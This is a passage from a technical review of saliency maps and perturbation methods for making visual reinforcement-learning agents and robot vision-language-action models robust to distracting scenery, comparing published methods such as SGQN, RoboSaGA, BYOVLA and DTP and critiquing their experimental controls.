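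The size of the mask matters too. When Bertoin and colleagues kept 5% of pixel values instead of 2%, the score on a pole-balancing task with hard videos fell from 569 to 457, though the score on a ball-catching task hardly changed. They chose the percentages by looking at a few masks, so the method relies partly on human judgement about what is relevant, not only on the agent's own saliency.

### Altering the pixels with low saliency

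RoboSaGA uses saliency to decide how strongly to alter each part of a training image. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, designed it for robots that learn by imitation, whose demonstrations often show the same table under the same light. It blends each training image x with an unrelated picture x₀:

x* = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x₀, with m = min(saliency, 0.8)

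Saliency is scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel with a saliency of 0.1 keeps 10% of its original value, and the other 90% comes from the unrelated picture. Even the most salient pixel keeps only 80% of its original value.

Zhuang and colleagues compute saliency with FullGrad, which combines input gradients with the contributions of the network's bias terms. They start the backward pass at the image encoder's output features, not at the action. The maps therefore show what the encoder responds to, including any features that the rest of the policy doesn't use.

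Computing saliency maps takes about 1.5 times as long as the training. RoboSaGA therefore stores old maps and recomputes them for only a tenth of each batch. This cut the time for altering a batch from 0.70 to 0.22 seconds and left the success rate practically unchanged.

Zhuang and colleagues tested three types of policy on four simulated tasks and one real pick-and-place task. They measured the gap between the success rate of an ordinary policy in the original scene and the success rate of each method in a changed scene, so lower is better:

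| Training method | Simulation, new backgrounds | Simulation, distractors | Simulation, average | Real robot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Cropping and colour changes | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| Cropping and SODA | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 | – |
| Cropping and uniform blending | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Cropping and RoboSaGA | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

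Uniform blending mixes every pixel half and half with the unrelated picture, whatever its saliency. It accounts for 0.36 of RoboSaGA's 0.46 improvement in simulation and 0.53 of its 0.66 improvement on the real robot. Saliency adds the remaining 0.10 and 0.13, which is still useful. On the real robot, uniform blending succeeded in about 80 of 120 trials and RoboSaGA in about 96. A difference that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the trials were independent. However, the trials seem to come from only one trained network per method and policy type, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the policies were retrained.

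Another variant, guided erasing, left the salient regions untouched and replaced everything else. On three simulated tasks, it handled distractors as well as RoboSaGA did (both had a gap of 0.06), but its gap with new backgrounds was 0.55, compared with 0.13 for RoboSaGA and 0.21 for uniform blending. Protecting the salient regions completely seems to be a mistake, because training does little to teach a policy to recognise the carrot in new surroundings if the carrot's pixels always look exactly as they did in the demonstrations.

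### Masks without pixel gradients

MaDi puts a small network, the Masker, in front of the actor and critic. The Masker multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. It learns only from the critic's loss, which rises if the Masker hides something the critic needs. Grooten and colleagues reported an average score of 664 for MaDi on the hard videos, compared with 626 for SGQN, although SGQN did much better on two of the six tasks. Gradient maps are therefore not essential for this kind of robustness. MaDi also adds only about 0.2% to the network's parameters, while SGQN adds about 25%.

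MaDi depends heavily on blended training images. Without them, it scored 183, hardly better than plain SAC at 175. If the background never changes, training does little to teach the Masker to hide it. Blending helps by making the background vary.

Task-aware Lipschitz augmentation, or TLDA, also decides which pixels to alter, but uses perturbations to do so. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, disturb a small area around each pixel and compute

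K = (change in the action probabilities) / (size of the change in the image)

For small disturbances, K, like the blur score, is closely related to the gradient. TLDA leaves pixels with an above-average K unchanged and strongly alters the rest, for example by blending. It beat earlier methods in 7 of 10 tests with new colours or video backgrounds.

### How a wrong focus could become permanent

Feeding saliency back into training strengthens whatever the network already relies on. Suppose a lamp in the toy kitchen always brightens as the gripper approaches the carrot. Let x be how close the gripper looks to the carrot and b the lamp's brightness, with b = x throughout training. If the correct value is x and the critic computes

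Q = w₁x + w₂b

then it is exactly right whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Its gradients are w₁ for the carrot and w₂ for the lamp.

Say the weights start at 0.4 and 0.6, and the mask keeps only the input with the larger gradient. The mask then keeps the lamp and removes the carrot. The consistency loss is

(w₁x + w₂b − w₂b)² = w₁²x²

which is smallest when w₁ = 0. The critic's ordinary loss keeps the sum of the weights at 1, so training ends with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The critic makes no errors in training, but if someone switches off the lamp, its estimate is zero however close the gripper is. Without the consistency loss, it would still have given 40% of the right answer.

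If the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the same process removes the lamp and leaves a critic that relies only on the carrot. The loop can therefore sharpen a roughly correct focus, but nothing in it favours the correct cue.

Saliency-guided blending has a similar weakness. Ordinary blending would disturb the lamp, making it a less reliable cue, but RoboSaGA disturbs it least if the policy already relies on it, and TLDA may not disturb it at all. Both methods can also scramble the carrot. RoboSaGA has some protection because it leaves half of each batch unaltered and blends at least 20% of another picture into every pixel of the images it alters. It also waits ten epochs before using the saliency maps so that the encoder can learn something about the task, but the encoder may first learn to detect a conspicuous lamp.

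Bertoin and colleagues also address the worry that SGQN's early maps are meaningless. They expect the first masks to keep pixels scattered at random over the image. Neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so the critic can still learn correct values from the pixels that remain, and its ordinary loss still penalises wrong values. This is a reasonable argument that bad early maps won't stop the agent from learning its training task, but it doesn't show which cue the agent will rely on when two predict reward equally well. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that many critics can fit the training data but few generalise.

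None of the experiments on SGQN, RoboSaGA, MaDi or TLDA described here adds a background cue that predicts reward or the expert's action. The hard videos are the closest test, because they remove shadows, which move with the agent and so carry information about its pose. SVEA scored 368 points lower on the hard videos than on the easy ones, while SGQN scored only 158 lower, so SGQN probably relied less on the shadows and the ground. But this is an easy test, because the agent's body shows its pose much more clearly than its shadow does.

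One of SGQN's failures may have happened because training made a wrong focus permanent. In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a box, SGQN scored 183.9 in training and beat the other methods in two of three test scenes. In the third scene it scored −72.0, worse than SODA (16.9), SVEA (−21.3) and even plain SAC (−59.6). Bertoin and colleagues suggest that this scene's colours and textures are especially difficult, and they call for further investigation. Training SGQN with the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Atari games would directly test whether it can make a wrong focus permanent.

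### Better scores don't prove that the maps are accurate

Masking or altering parts of an image can act as regularisation, keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely, so it might help even if the masks were in the wrong places. The obvious control experiment is to train with masks of the same size in random positions.

Yuan and colleagues ran a control of this kind, preserving random patches instead of the pixels with high K. The random patches slowed learning on some tasks, which suggests that the choice of pixels matters. But they compared learning only in the training environment, so the control doesn't show whether random patches would have made the agents equally robust to new scenery.

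RoboSaGA's comparison with uniform blending measures robustness, but uniform blending also differs from saliency-guided blending in how strongly it alters the image overall. Using the saliency map of a different, randomly chosen image would keep the range of blending strengths the same and change only their locations in the image.

Bertoin and colleagues report no random-mask control for SGQN. A control using edge-detector masks would be just as informative, because Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation can resemble an edge detector. If outline masks worked equally well, SGQN's scores would be little evidence of what the critic had learned. Bertoin and colleagues did check the trained agents with other attribution methods, including one that covers parts of the image, and the maps still mostly highlighted the agent's body. This avoids judging the agents by the same maps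 that trained them, but they compared the results only by eye.

RoboSaGA's maps often look wrong. While a robot was lifting a nut, the saliency moved away from the nut. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the policy was using its memory, joint positions and other camera. On a task with two arms, the policy without memory had the most sensible-looking maps, but RoboSaGA raised its success rate with new backgrounds to only 5%. Two policies that used past observations reached 20% and 58%, although their maps were harder to interpret. The maps may not explain this difference, because the policies are of different kinds, but the results show that a map that looks right doesn't guarantee robustness.

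The maps also contained a diamond-shaped artefact. According to a later note on the project's code page, *RoboSaGA* (zheyu-zhuang), one of the network's layers imposed this pattern on the gradients because its calculation multiplies by fixed image coordinates. The updated code replaces that layer. The improvements in the original experiments therefore occurred even though the maps partly reflected the network's design.

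### Taking relevance from outside the policy

Some methods avoid the feedback loop by getting the map from a person or another model. Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024), in *ViSaRL*, had people click on the relevant parts of a few images, then used the clicks to train a network to predict saliency maps for new images. On four simulated manipulation tasks, adding the map as an extra input channel raised the average success rate from 46% to 58%. With a transformer encoder that was also pretrained on the maps, the rate rose from 48% to 65%.

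But multiplying the image by the human-based map lowered success from 46% to 36%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the encoder did not distinguish well between similar masked images. Even a map based on human judgement can reduce success if the method uses it to remove information.

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human with a vision-language model, which takes images and text. The model infers the task from sample frames of a demonstration and identifies the objects that matter for the expert's action. A detector tracks these objects, and training penalises activity in the policy's image features elsewhere in the picture.

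Gong and colleagues also planted misleading cues. In a driving simulator, they added icons to the image that showed braking, steering and throttle, so a policy could learn to copy the icons instead of watching the road. On a real robot, they put irrelevant objects in the background. They compared their method with ordinary imitation learning:

| Test | Ordinary imitation | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
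| Driving score, new routes | 12.20 | 30.17 |
| Driving score, new routes with icons | 8.83 | 26.76 |
| Lifting a carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lifting a carrot with irrelevant objects | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pulling a pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pulling a pot with irrelevant objects | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The self-guided methods need this kind of test, and using outside judgement about relevance worked well in it. The comparison doesn't include SGQN or RoboSaGA, so it doesn't show that they would have failed.

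AutoFocus-IL's gains depended on more than choosing the right objects. Its maps also include faded traces of where each object was in the last few frames. Averaged over old and new routes, with and without icons, the driving score was 41.0 with these traces, 28.3 without them, and 25.4 for ordinary imitation. The outside model judges the objects only when one enters or leaves the scene, so it can miss a change in relevance. For example, the map may not change if a pedestrian already in view steps off the pavement.

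### Recent scores

SGQN no longer leads its benchmark. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, a paper from 2026, still uses SGQN, TLDA and ViSaRL as baselines, but newer methods have overtaken SGQN on the hard videos. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) gives these scores, including those of its own method, ACO-MoE:

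| Task | SVEA | SGQN | SMG | ACO-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 510 | 599 | 764 | 845 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 353 | 710 | 910 | 490 |
| Walker standing | 814 | 870 | 955 | 971 |

SMG, another recent method, beats SGQN on all three tasks by 85 to 200 points. ACO-MoE wins two of them but does much worse than SGQN at spinning the object, so the ranking still depends on the task.

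World models have also become competitive at this kind of generalisation. *From Observations to Events* (2026) tested a world-model agent on an expanded version of the benchmark, with changes to both colours and backgrounds. Although the agent was not designed for the benchmark, it slightly outperformed SADA, a leading method that was designed for it and that trains on pairs of original and altered images.

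## Can saliency guide large robot models while they run?

Retraining a large robot model for each new kitchen takes data and computing power that most users don't have. They can instead edit the camera image before it reaches the model, but they need a way to choose which objects to remove or which parts of the image the model should ignore.

Besides saliency, this choice requires a source of information about what the task involves. The kitchen arm may respond to both the carrot and the towel, and only the instruction identifies which one is relevant.

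Influence from an irrelevant region isn't always harmful. In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) traced the motor commands of trained robot arms back to points in the camera image. Some high-scoring points lay on bare desk or background, and in a door-opening task these points scored higher than the rest. The arm still completed every task. A fixed spot on a desk can be a useful landmark if the desk stays the same.

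### Painting out the distractions

Hancock and colleagues call their method Bring Your Own VLA (BYOVLA) because it works with any robot model that accepts an image and an instruction. Before the arm moves, GPT-4o receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects and backgrounds that the task doesn't involve. This takes less than three seconds and costs less than a cent. A segmentation model then outlines each listed item.

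BYOVLA blurs one listed object at a time and runs the robot model again. Octo, one of the two models in the experiments, plans a few steps ahead and partly at random, so BYOVLA draws five plans from the original image and five from the blurred one. The object's score is the average distance between them:

Δ = (1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ‖pₜᵏ − p̃ₜᵏ‖

Here pₜᵏ is the gripper's planned movement at step t of plan k, p̃ₜᵏ is the same movement planned from the blurred image, K is the number of plans and T is the number of steps. The score leaves out rotation and gripper opening, which mattered little because the arm always started above the object it had to pick up.

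If the score reaches 2 mm, an inpainting model erases the object and fills the gap with plausible surroundings. Blurring had too little effect on backgrounds, so BYOVLA adds noise to them instead. If a background's score reaches 1 mm, BYOVLA repaints it in random neutral colours until the score falls below 1 mm.

The 2 mm threshold came partly from trial and error. Hancock and colleagues blurred irrelevant objects in 60 scenes from a public set of robot recordings, where a quarter of the scores exceeded 5 mm. They then lowered the threshold after a few trials in their own kitchen. Octo's planning is also random, so two plans for the same image differ, and even an object with no influence scores above zero. If Octo draws the two sets of plans independently, and each coordinate of a movement has a standard deviation of σ, that score is about 2.3σ, so a standard deviation of only 0.9 mm would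 reach the threshold. Starting both sets from the same random numbers would reduce this noise.

On a counter without distractors, Octo put the carrot on the plate in 67% of trials. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points, and BYOVLA restored it. With 30 trials per method, the difference is about 12 successes, which is too many to attribute to chance. Neither erasing every object on GPT-4o's list nor using Grad-CAM to choose which of them to erase restored the original rate.

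Hancock and colleagues suggest that erasing everything failed because Octo had trained on cluttered kitchens. A cleared counter with traces of inpainting may resemble those training images less than a cluttered counter does. This is a good reason to edit as little as possible and the main argument for measuring sensitivity.

The results for the other model, OpenVLA, don't support that argument. OpenVLA always put an eggplant in a pot when there were no distractors, and a more cluttered scene lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of these points, but so did erasing everything on the list. GPT-4o often missed irrelevant objects, particularly the lids on the stove, which probably limited both methods. The evidence that choosing by sensitivity helps therefore comes mostly from the experiments with Octo.

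Erasing a random selection of the listed objects would have been a useful control. In one Octo trial, the arm succeeded when BYOVLA erased the towel, the orange and the donut, but failed when the knife and the cup were erased as well. Erasing any three of the five objects would have left more of the real image in place than erasing all five, so some of BYOVLA's advantage may come from making fewer edits.

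### The Grad-CAM baseline

BYOVLA's comparison with Grad-CAM is weak evidence about object scores, because the Grad-CAM map was computed from attention rather than pixel gradients. Attention is the set of weights a transformer uses to combine information from words and image patches. Hancock and colleagues took the attention between the instruction's words and the image patches at layer 6, halfway through Octo, and multiplied it by its gradient to get a 16 by 16 grid of scores.

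Several details could have made this map miss a distractor. It covers one layer and only the connection between the image and the instruction, though the image can also affect the action by other routes. Averaging the signed gradients over the words before multiplying lets opposite effects cancel. The method then kept only scores in the top quarter of the map's range, so one very strong patch could exclude all the others. BYOVLA used a fixed threshold in millimetres, so the comparison changed both the signal and the selection rule.

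The result is evidence against this particular map. Hancock and colleagues already had the outlines of the objects but did not average pixel gradients within them. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) also applied a modified Grad-CAM to Octo, but used it to investigate why the model failed in industrial simulations. This use is less demanding because a person can check the map before acting on it.

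### What each method costs

A gradient scores every region at once, while blurring takes at least one forward pass per region. GPT-4o's list is short, though, which limits the difference in passes. OpenVLA always gives the same action for the same image, so BYOVLA needed only one pass for the original image and seven for the blurred ones, one for each distracting object in the scene. OpenVLA ran about six times a second on the team's graphics card, so eight passes in a row would take about 1.3 seconds.

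A backward pass that carries the gradient only to the pixels needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so an object score would take roughly a third of a second. Differentiating the three directions of movement separately, to avoid cancellation between them, would take three backward passes and about two thirds of a second. Gradients would be two to four times as fast here. The advantage would be much larger with 200 regions, but few kitchens have that many objects that need checking.

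Probing Octo takes more computation because it requires 30 plans, five for each of six images, although a graphics card can compute many of them together. Segmentation, blurring and inpainting together took about two seconds, enough time for Octo to produce 26 plans at its normal speed. Hancock and colleagues ran the probe only once, before the arm moved, because repeating it at every step brought no improvement. They suggest repetition didn't help because the tasks were simple and the scene was static.

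Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights and enough memory to store the intermediate values of the forward pass, while blurring only requires sending in images and reading out actions. Blurring also runs the model exactly as the robot would, without cutting the links between denoising steps as GRAF-VLA does.

### Hiding patches while the robot works

*GRAF-VLA* tests its saliency maps in closed loop, where the robot acts on the altered images and its actions affect what it sees next. This shows whether the robot can still finish its task, which a test on a single image can't. The experiments use Evo-1, a small VLA, on 50 tasks from Meta-World and four sets of tasks from LIBERO, both simulated benchmarks. Every 14 or 15 steps, the method ranks the image patches again and hides either the highest-ranked patches or all the others.

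The table gives success rates in per cent. "Attention" ranks patches by raw attention in the network's early layers, without gradients.

| Patches | Meta-World, random | Meta-World, attention | Meta-World, GRAF-VLA | LIBERO, random | LIBERO, attention | LIBERO, GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide top 10% | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| Hide top 30% | 49.2 | 17.0 | 6.6 | 80.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
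| Show only top 10% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Show only top 30% | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| Show only top 50% | 29.6 | 41.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |

Both maps find patches that the robot needs. On LIBERO, hiding a random 30% of the image barely affected the robot, while hiding the 30% that either map ranked highest made it fail almost every time. This is much stronger evidence that the robot relies on those patches than a sensible-looking map would be.

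The case for adding gradients is less clear. GRAF-VLA was far better than raw attention on Meta-World, but worse on LIBERO when only a small part of the image was hidden or shown. The comparison also favours GRAF-VLA a little, because its settings were tuned on these benchmarks, while the attention method kept its published settings.

A second test on Meta-World measured how far hiding patches moved the planned actions, without having the robot carry them out. Raw attention did slightly better on this test, as hiding its top 20% of patches moved the actions by 15.1 on the paper's scale, compared with 14.8 for GRAF-VLA. But when the robot acted on the altered image, hiding GRAF-VLA's top patches caused many more failures. BYOVLA's score also measures the size of a shift, so it may not reflect how much the shift affects the task. For example, a 2 mm shift may be harmless above the counter but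 determine whether the grasp succeeds if it happens just before the gripper closes.

The maps would also need careful interpretation in a method like BYOVLA. When the instruction was to put a bowl on a plate, the GRAF-VLA map at first highlighted a bottle in both camera views and only faintly marked the bowl. A method that combined this map with a list of irrelevant objects would select the bottle for removal, which might well be correct. The highlighted corners are harder to interpret. If the network uses those patches to store information about the whole scene, repainting the wall there may not change anything that matters.

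### Dropping patches inside the model

Another option is to make the network ignore parts of the image without changing the image itself. *DTP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes "distracting" tokens, where a token is the list of numbers that represents an image patch inside the model. The method treats the patches that the instruction's words attend to most as the important region. It then drops any patch outside this region if the model, while producing an action, attends to it more than a set multiple of the highest attention inside the region.

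The second source of information is the model's own processing of the instruction, so this doesn't require GPT-4o. But if the model connects the instruction to the wrong object, DTP may protect that object and drop the right one.

On four simulated tasks, DTP raised the average success rate from 29.2% to 37.5% for SpatialVLA, from 6.2% to 11.5% for Nora and from 68.7% to 74.0% for UniVLA. These percentages are consistent with 24 trials per task, which would mean SpatialVLA succeeded in 36 of 96 trials instead of 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The controls are more informative. Dropping random patches outside the important region lowered the success rates of all three models, with SpatialVLA's falling to 17.7%, so content that seems irrelevant to the instruction can still be useful to the model.

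DTP's gains also disappeared when Li and colleagues left out a step that smooths the relevance map and suppresses its corners. SpatialVLA fell back to 29.2%, and the other two models did slightly worse than without DTP. So DTP depends on correcting the same kind of corner highlighting that appears in GRAF-VLA's maps.

They also found that the models paid more attention to unimportant regions in episodes that failed. The gap was widest in the middle of an episode, when the robot was grasping and moving the object. This doesn't establish whether the misplaced attention led to the failures or resulted from them. After the arm misses the carrot, the model sees unfamiliar images, which could spread its attention more widely.

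In tests by Zhao and colleagues, who used DTP as a baseline for their own method, STAR, its results were mixed:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | With DTP | With STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.5, SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
| GR00T-N1.5, LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 47.7% | 50.1% |

DTP helped one model and made little difference to the others. Its settings can matter a lot, so different ones might have worked better, but a user with a new robot would also struggle to choose them.

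### More gradient on the right object

Zhao and colleagues noticed that masking the target object changed π0.5's internal state less in the last layers than in the middle ones, as if information about the object were fading before it reached the action. Their method, STAR, carries part of each layer's update over to the next throughout the final third of the network, without removing anything. It carries over more when the arm is moving steadily and less when the arm is turning or making fine adjustments.

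They then computed the share of the pixel gradient that fell on the target object. STAR raised this share in all five versions of LIBERO-PRO, which vary the wording, the objects' appearance, their positions, the task or the surroundings. But a larger share did not reliably come with better control. π0.5's success rate fell slightly in three of the five versions, and nearly all of the average gain came from the version with changed tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%.

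The masking test has a similar complication, because STAR made the model more sensitive to masking in general and only slightly more selective about what was masked. Masking the target changed the internal state by 8.7% of its size with STAR, up from 5.6% without it. Zhao and colleagues also masked background areas of the same size as controls. The target's effect was 1.98 times that of the stronger control with STAR, up from 1.81 times without it. Dividing the figures shows that the stronger control's effect also rose, from about 3.1% to 4.4%.

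Attention maps barely changed when Zhao and colleagues switched STAR on. This favours gradients, because a gradient can reflect a change in how strongly the action depends on the object even if the attention stays the same.

### Gradients with respect to position

Lee and colleagues developed SeeR-VLA, a method that gives a robot model a second image alongside the colour image. Each pixel in the second image stores the 3D position of the surface it shows, relative to the gripper. They differentiated the planned movement over the next 25 steps with respect to both images. The position gradients were concentrated on the target object, while the colour gradients were spread more widely.

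A follow-up experiment tested masking on eight simulated pick-and-place tasks. Hiding the positions of the target and the robot, but leaving the colours visible, lowered success from 52.9% to 42.1%. Moving the same mask to an irrelevant place gave 51.5%, and hiding the same number of scattered pixels gave 52.5%. The drop therefore came from losing those particular positions rather than from masking itself. But the mask covered the robot as well as the target, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the target.

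Position gradients may suit control better than colour gradients. If someone moves the carrot by a millimetre, its stored positions change by a millimetre, so a straight-line approximation should predict the effect on the arm quite well. In a colour image, the same movement leaves most pixels unchanged but greatly changes a few along the carrot's edges. It would be worth testing whether position gradients also predict the effects of larger movements.

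### Landmarks and routes

The largest test concerns robots that follow route instructions such as "walk past the sofa". In *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 7,228 situations in which the instruction named one visible landmark, and ran eight published models on all of them. They checked whether each model's saliency map highlighted the landmark and whether its next action was acceptable compared with an expert's.

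A map passed if the landmark received more of the total score than nearly all copies of its outline placed elsewhere in the image. Pass rates ranged from 11.4% to 65.4%, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the maps did tend to highlight landmarks. But whether a map passed was almost unrelated to whether the action was acceptable. Only two of the 60 combinations of model, type of map and choice of current or past frames showed a statistically supported positive link.

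Both of these came from gradient maps of one model, StreamVLN. The maps highlighted the landmark four to five percentage points more often when the model's action was acceptable. The type of map could reverse the result. For Uni-NaVid, gradient maps suggested a weak positive link, while attention maps and maps that multiplied attention by gradient suggested a negative one.

Sun and colleagues also replaced the landmark with a plain colour and, as a control, made the same edit elsewhere in the image. Blanking out whole frames changed the output in all 23 configurations they tested, but only six responded more strongly to the landmark edit than to the control. The extra saliency a map gave the landmark correlated positively with the landmark's extra effect on the output in every configuration, but the median correlation was 0.047, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation.

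These findings count against using such maps in place of interventions, with some qualifications. A robot in a straight corridor can take an acceptable step without using the landmark, so the missing link to good actions may be due more to the situations than to the maps. The plain patch also kept the landmark's outline, which might have been enough to recognise it. Most importantly, the gradient maps used gradients with respect to attention weights for seven of the eight models and image features for the eighth, so pixel gradients might have done better or worse.

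### When the relevant object changes

BYOVLA gets one list from GPT-4o at the start and keeps it until the end. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the most important object changes along the way. For example, a robot that puts an object into a container has to find the object first and the container later. They trained a policy by imitation on 100 uncluttered demonstrations per task, then added similar-looking objects and containers to the scene.

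Adding three objects of the same colour as the target lowered the rate of successful picking from nearly 100% to 39.2%, though the robot almost always finished the task when it picked up the right object. Adding two containers of the same shape as the right one left the picking rate at 97.5%, but only 33.9% of the objects the robot lifted ended up in the right container. In both cases, the policy could still perform the movements but often directed them at the wrong object or container.

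This points to a weakness in running a sensitivity test only once. At the start of the task, blurring a spare container might hardly change the planned movement, because the robot is still reaching for the object. BYOVLA would then leave the container in the image, where it could disrupt the end of the task. Hancock and colleagues expect repeated tests to help in scenes where things move, but they could be needed even on a counter where nothing else moves.

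The relevant object can also depend on what the robot observes. In a small test with π0.5, the state of a medical instrument determined where the robot had to put it. A version of the model trained with a visual cue marking the right place chose correctly in 5 of 10 trials without the cue and in all 10 with it. A list of irrelevant objects to remove, made before the robot inspected the instrument, could have included the correct destination.

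Chavan and colleagues also found that a policy can learn to ignore distractors and still misplace objects. Adding artificial distractors to the training images made the policy's internal state almost completely unaffected by real ones, but the policy correctly placed only 66.3% of the objects it lifted. Another version, which also learned to attend to the currently relevant object and received a picture of it, was slightly more affected by distractors but correctly placed every object it lifted. Its internal state also encoded the container's location more clearly.

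Editing the image can't help if the policy isn't using the image to find its target. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five VLAs almost always closed it where the requested object had been during training, even though a different object was now there. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named another object, some models still went to the old place, while π-family models went to where the newly named object had been during training.

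### Gradients or perturbations?

Perturbations are currently a better guide than gradients for deciding what to erase from a robot's view. Erasing an object is a large change, and blurring it is a much closer approximation than the infinitesimal change in brightness that a gradient measures. There are usually few enough candidates to test one by one, and the test works without access to the model's weights. The weak correlations in the navigation audit also suggest that attention and gradient maps can't replace interventions, at least in the forms tested there.

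BYOVLA's blur test could be improved by erasing each object with the inpainting model and measuring how far the action moves, since that is the edit the robot will receive. BYOVLA already does something similar for backgrounds, which it repaints and then tests again. Even the improved test would not show whether an edit helps, because a large shift can make the action better or worse.

Gradients are more attractive when there are too many regions to test separately, or when the scene changes so quickly that the robot needs a new ranking several times a second. They could also be used to choose a few objects to blur. But an object whose effect is saturated could get a tiny gradient and be left out of the blur test, so this shortcut would need to be checked against the results of blurring every object in the same images.

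None of these experiments compares pooled pixel gradients with perturbations in the same pipeline. BYOVLA would suit such a comparison, with every version using the same list from GPT-4o, the same outlines and the same number of erased objects. The versions would choose which objects to erase by pixel gradients, by blurring, by trial erasure or at random. Including spare containers would show whether each method has to repeat its ranking during the task. The experiment would need more than BYOVLA's 30 trials per method, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 67% and 50% requires about 130 trials of each.
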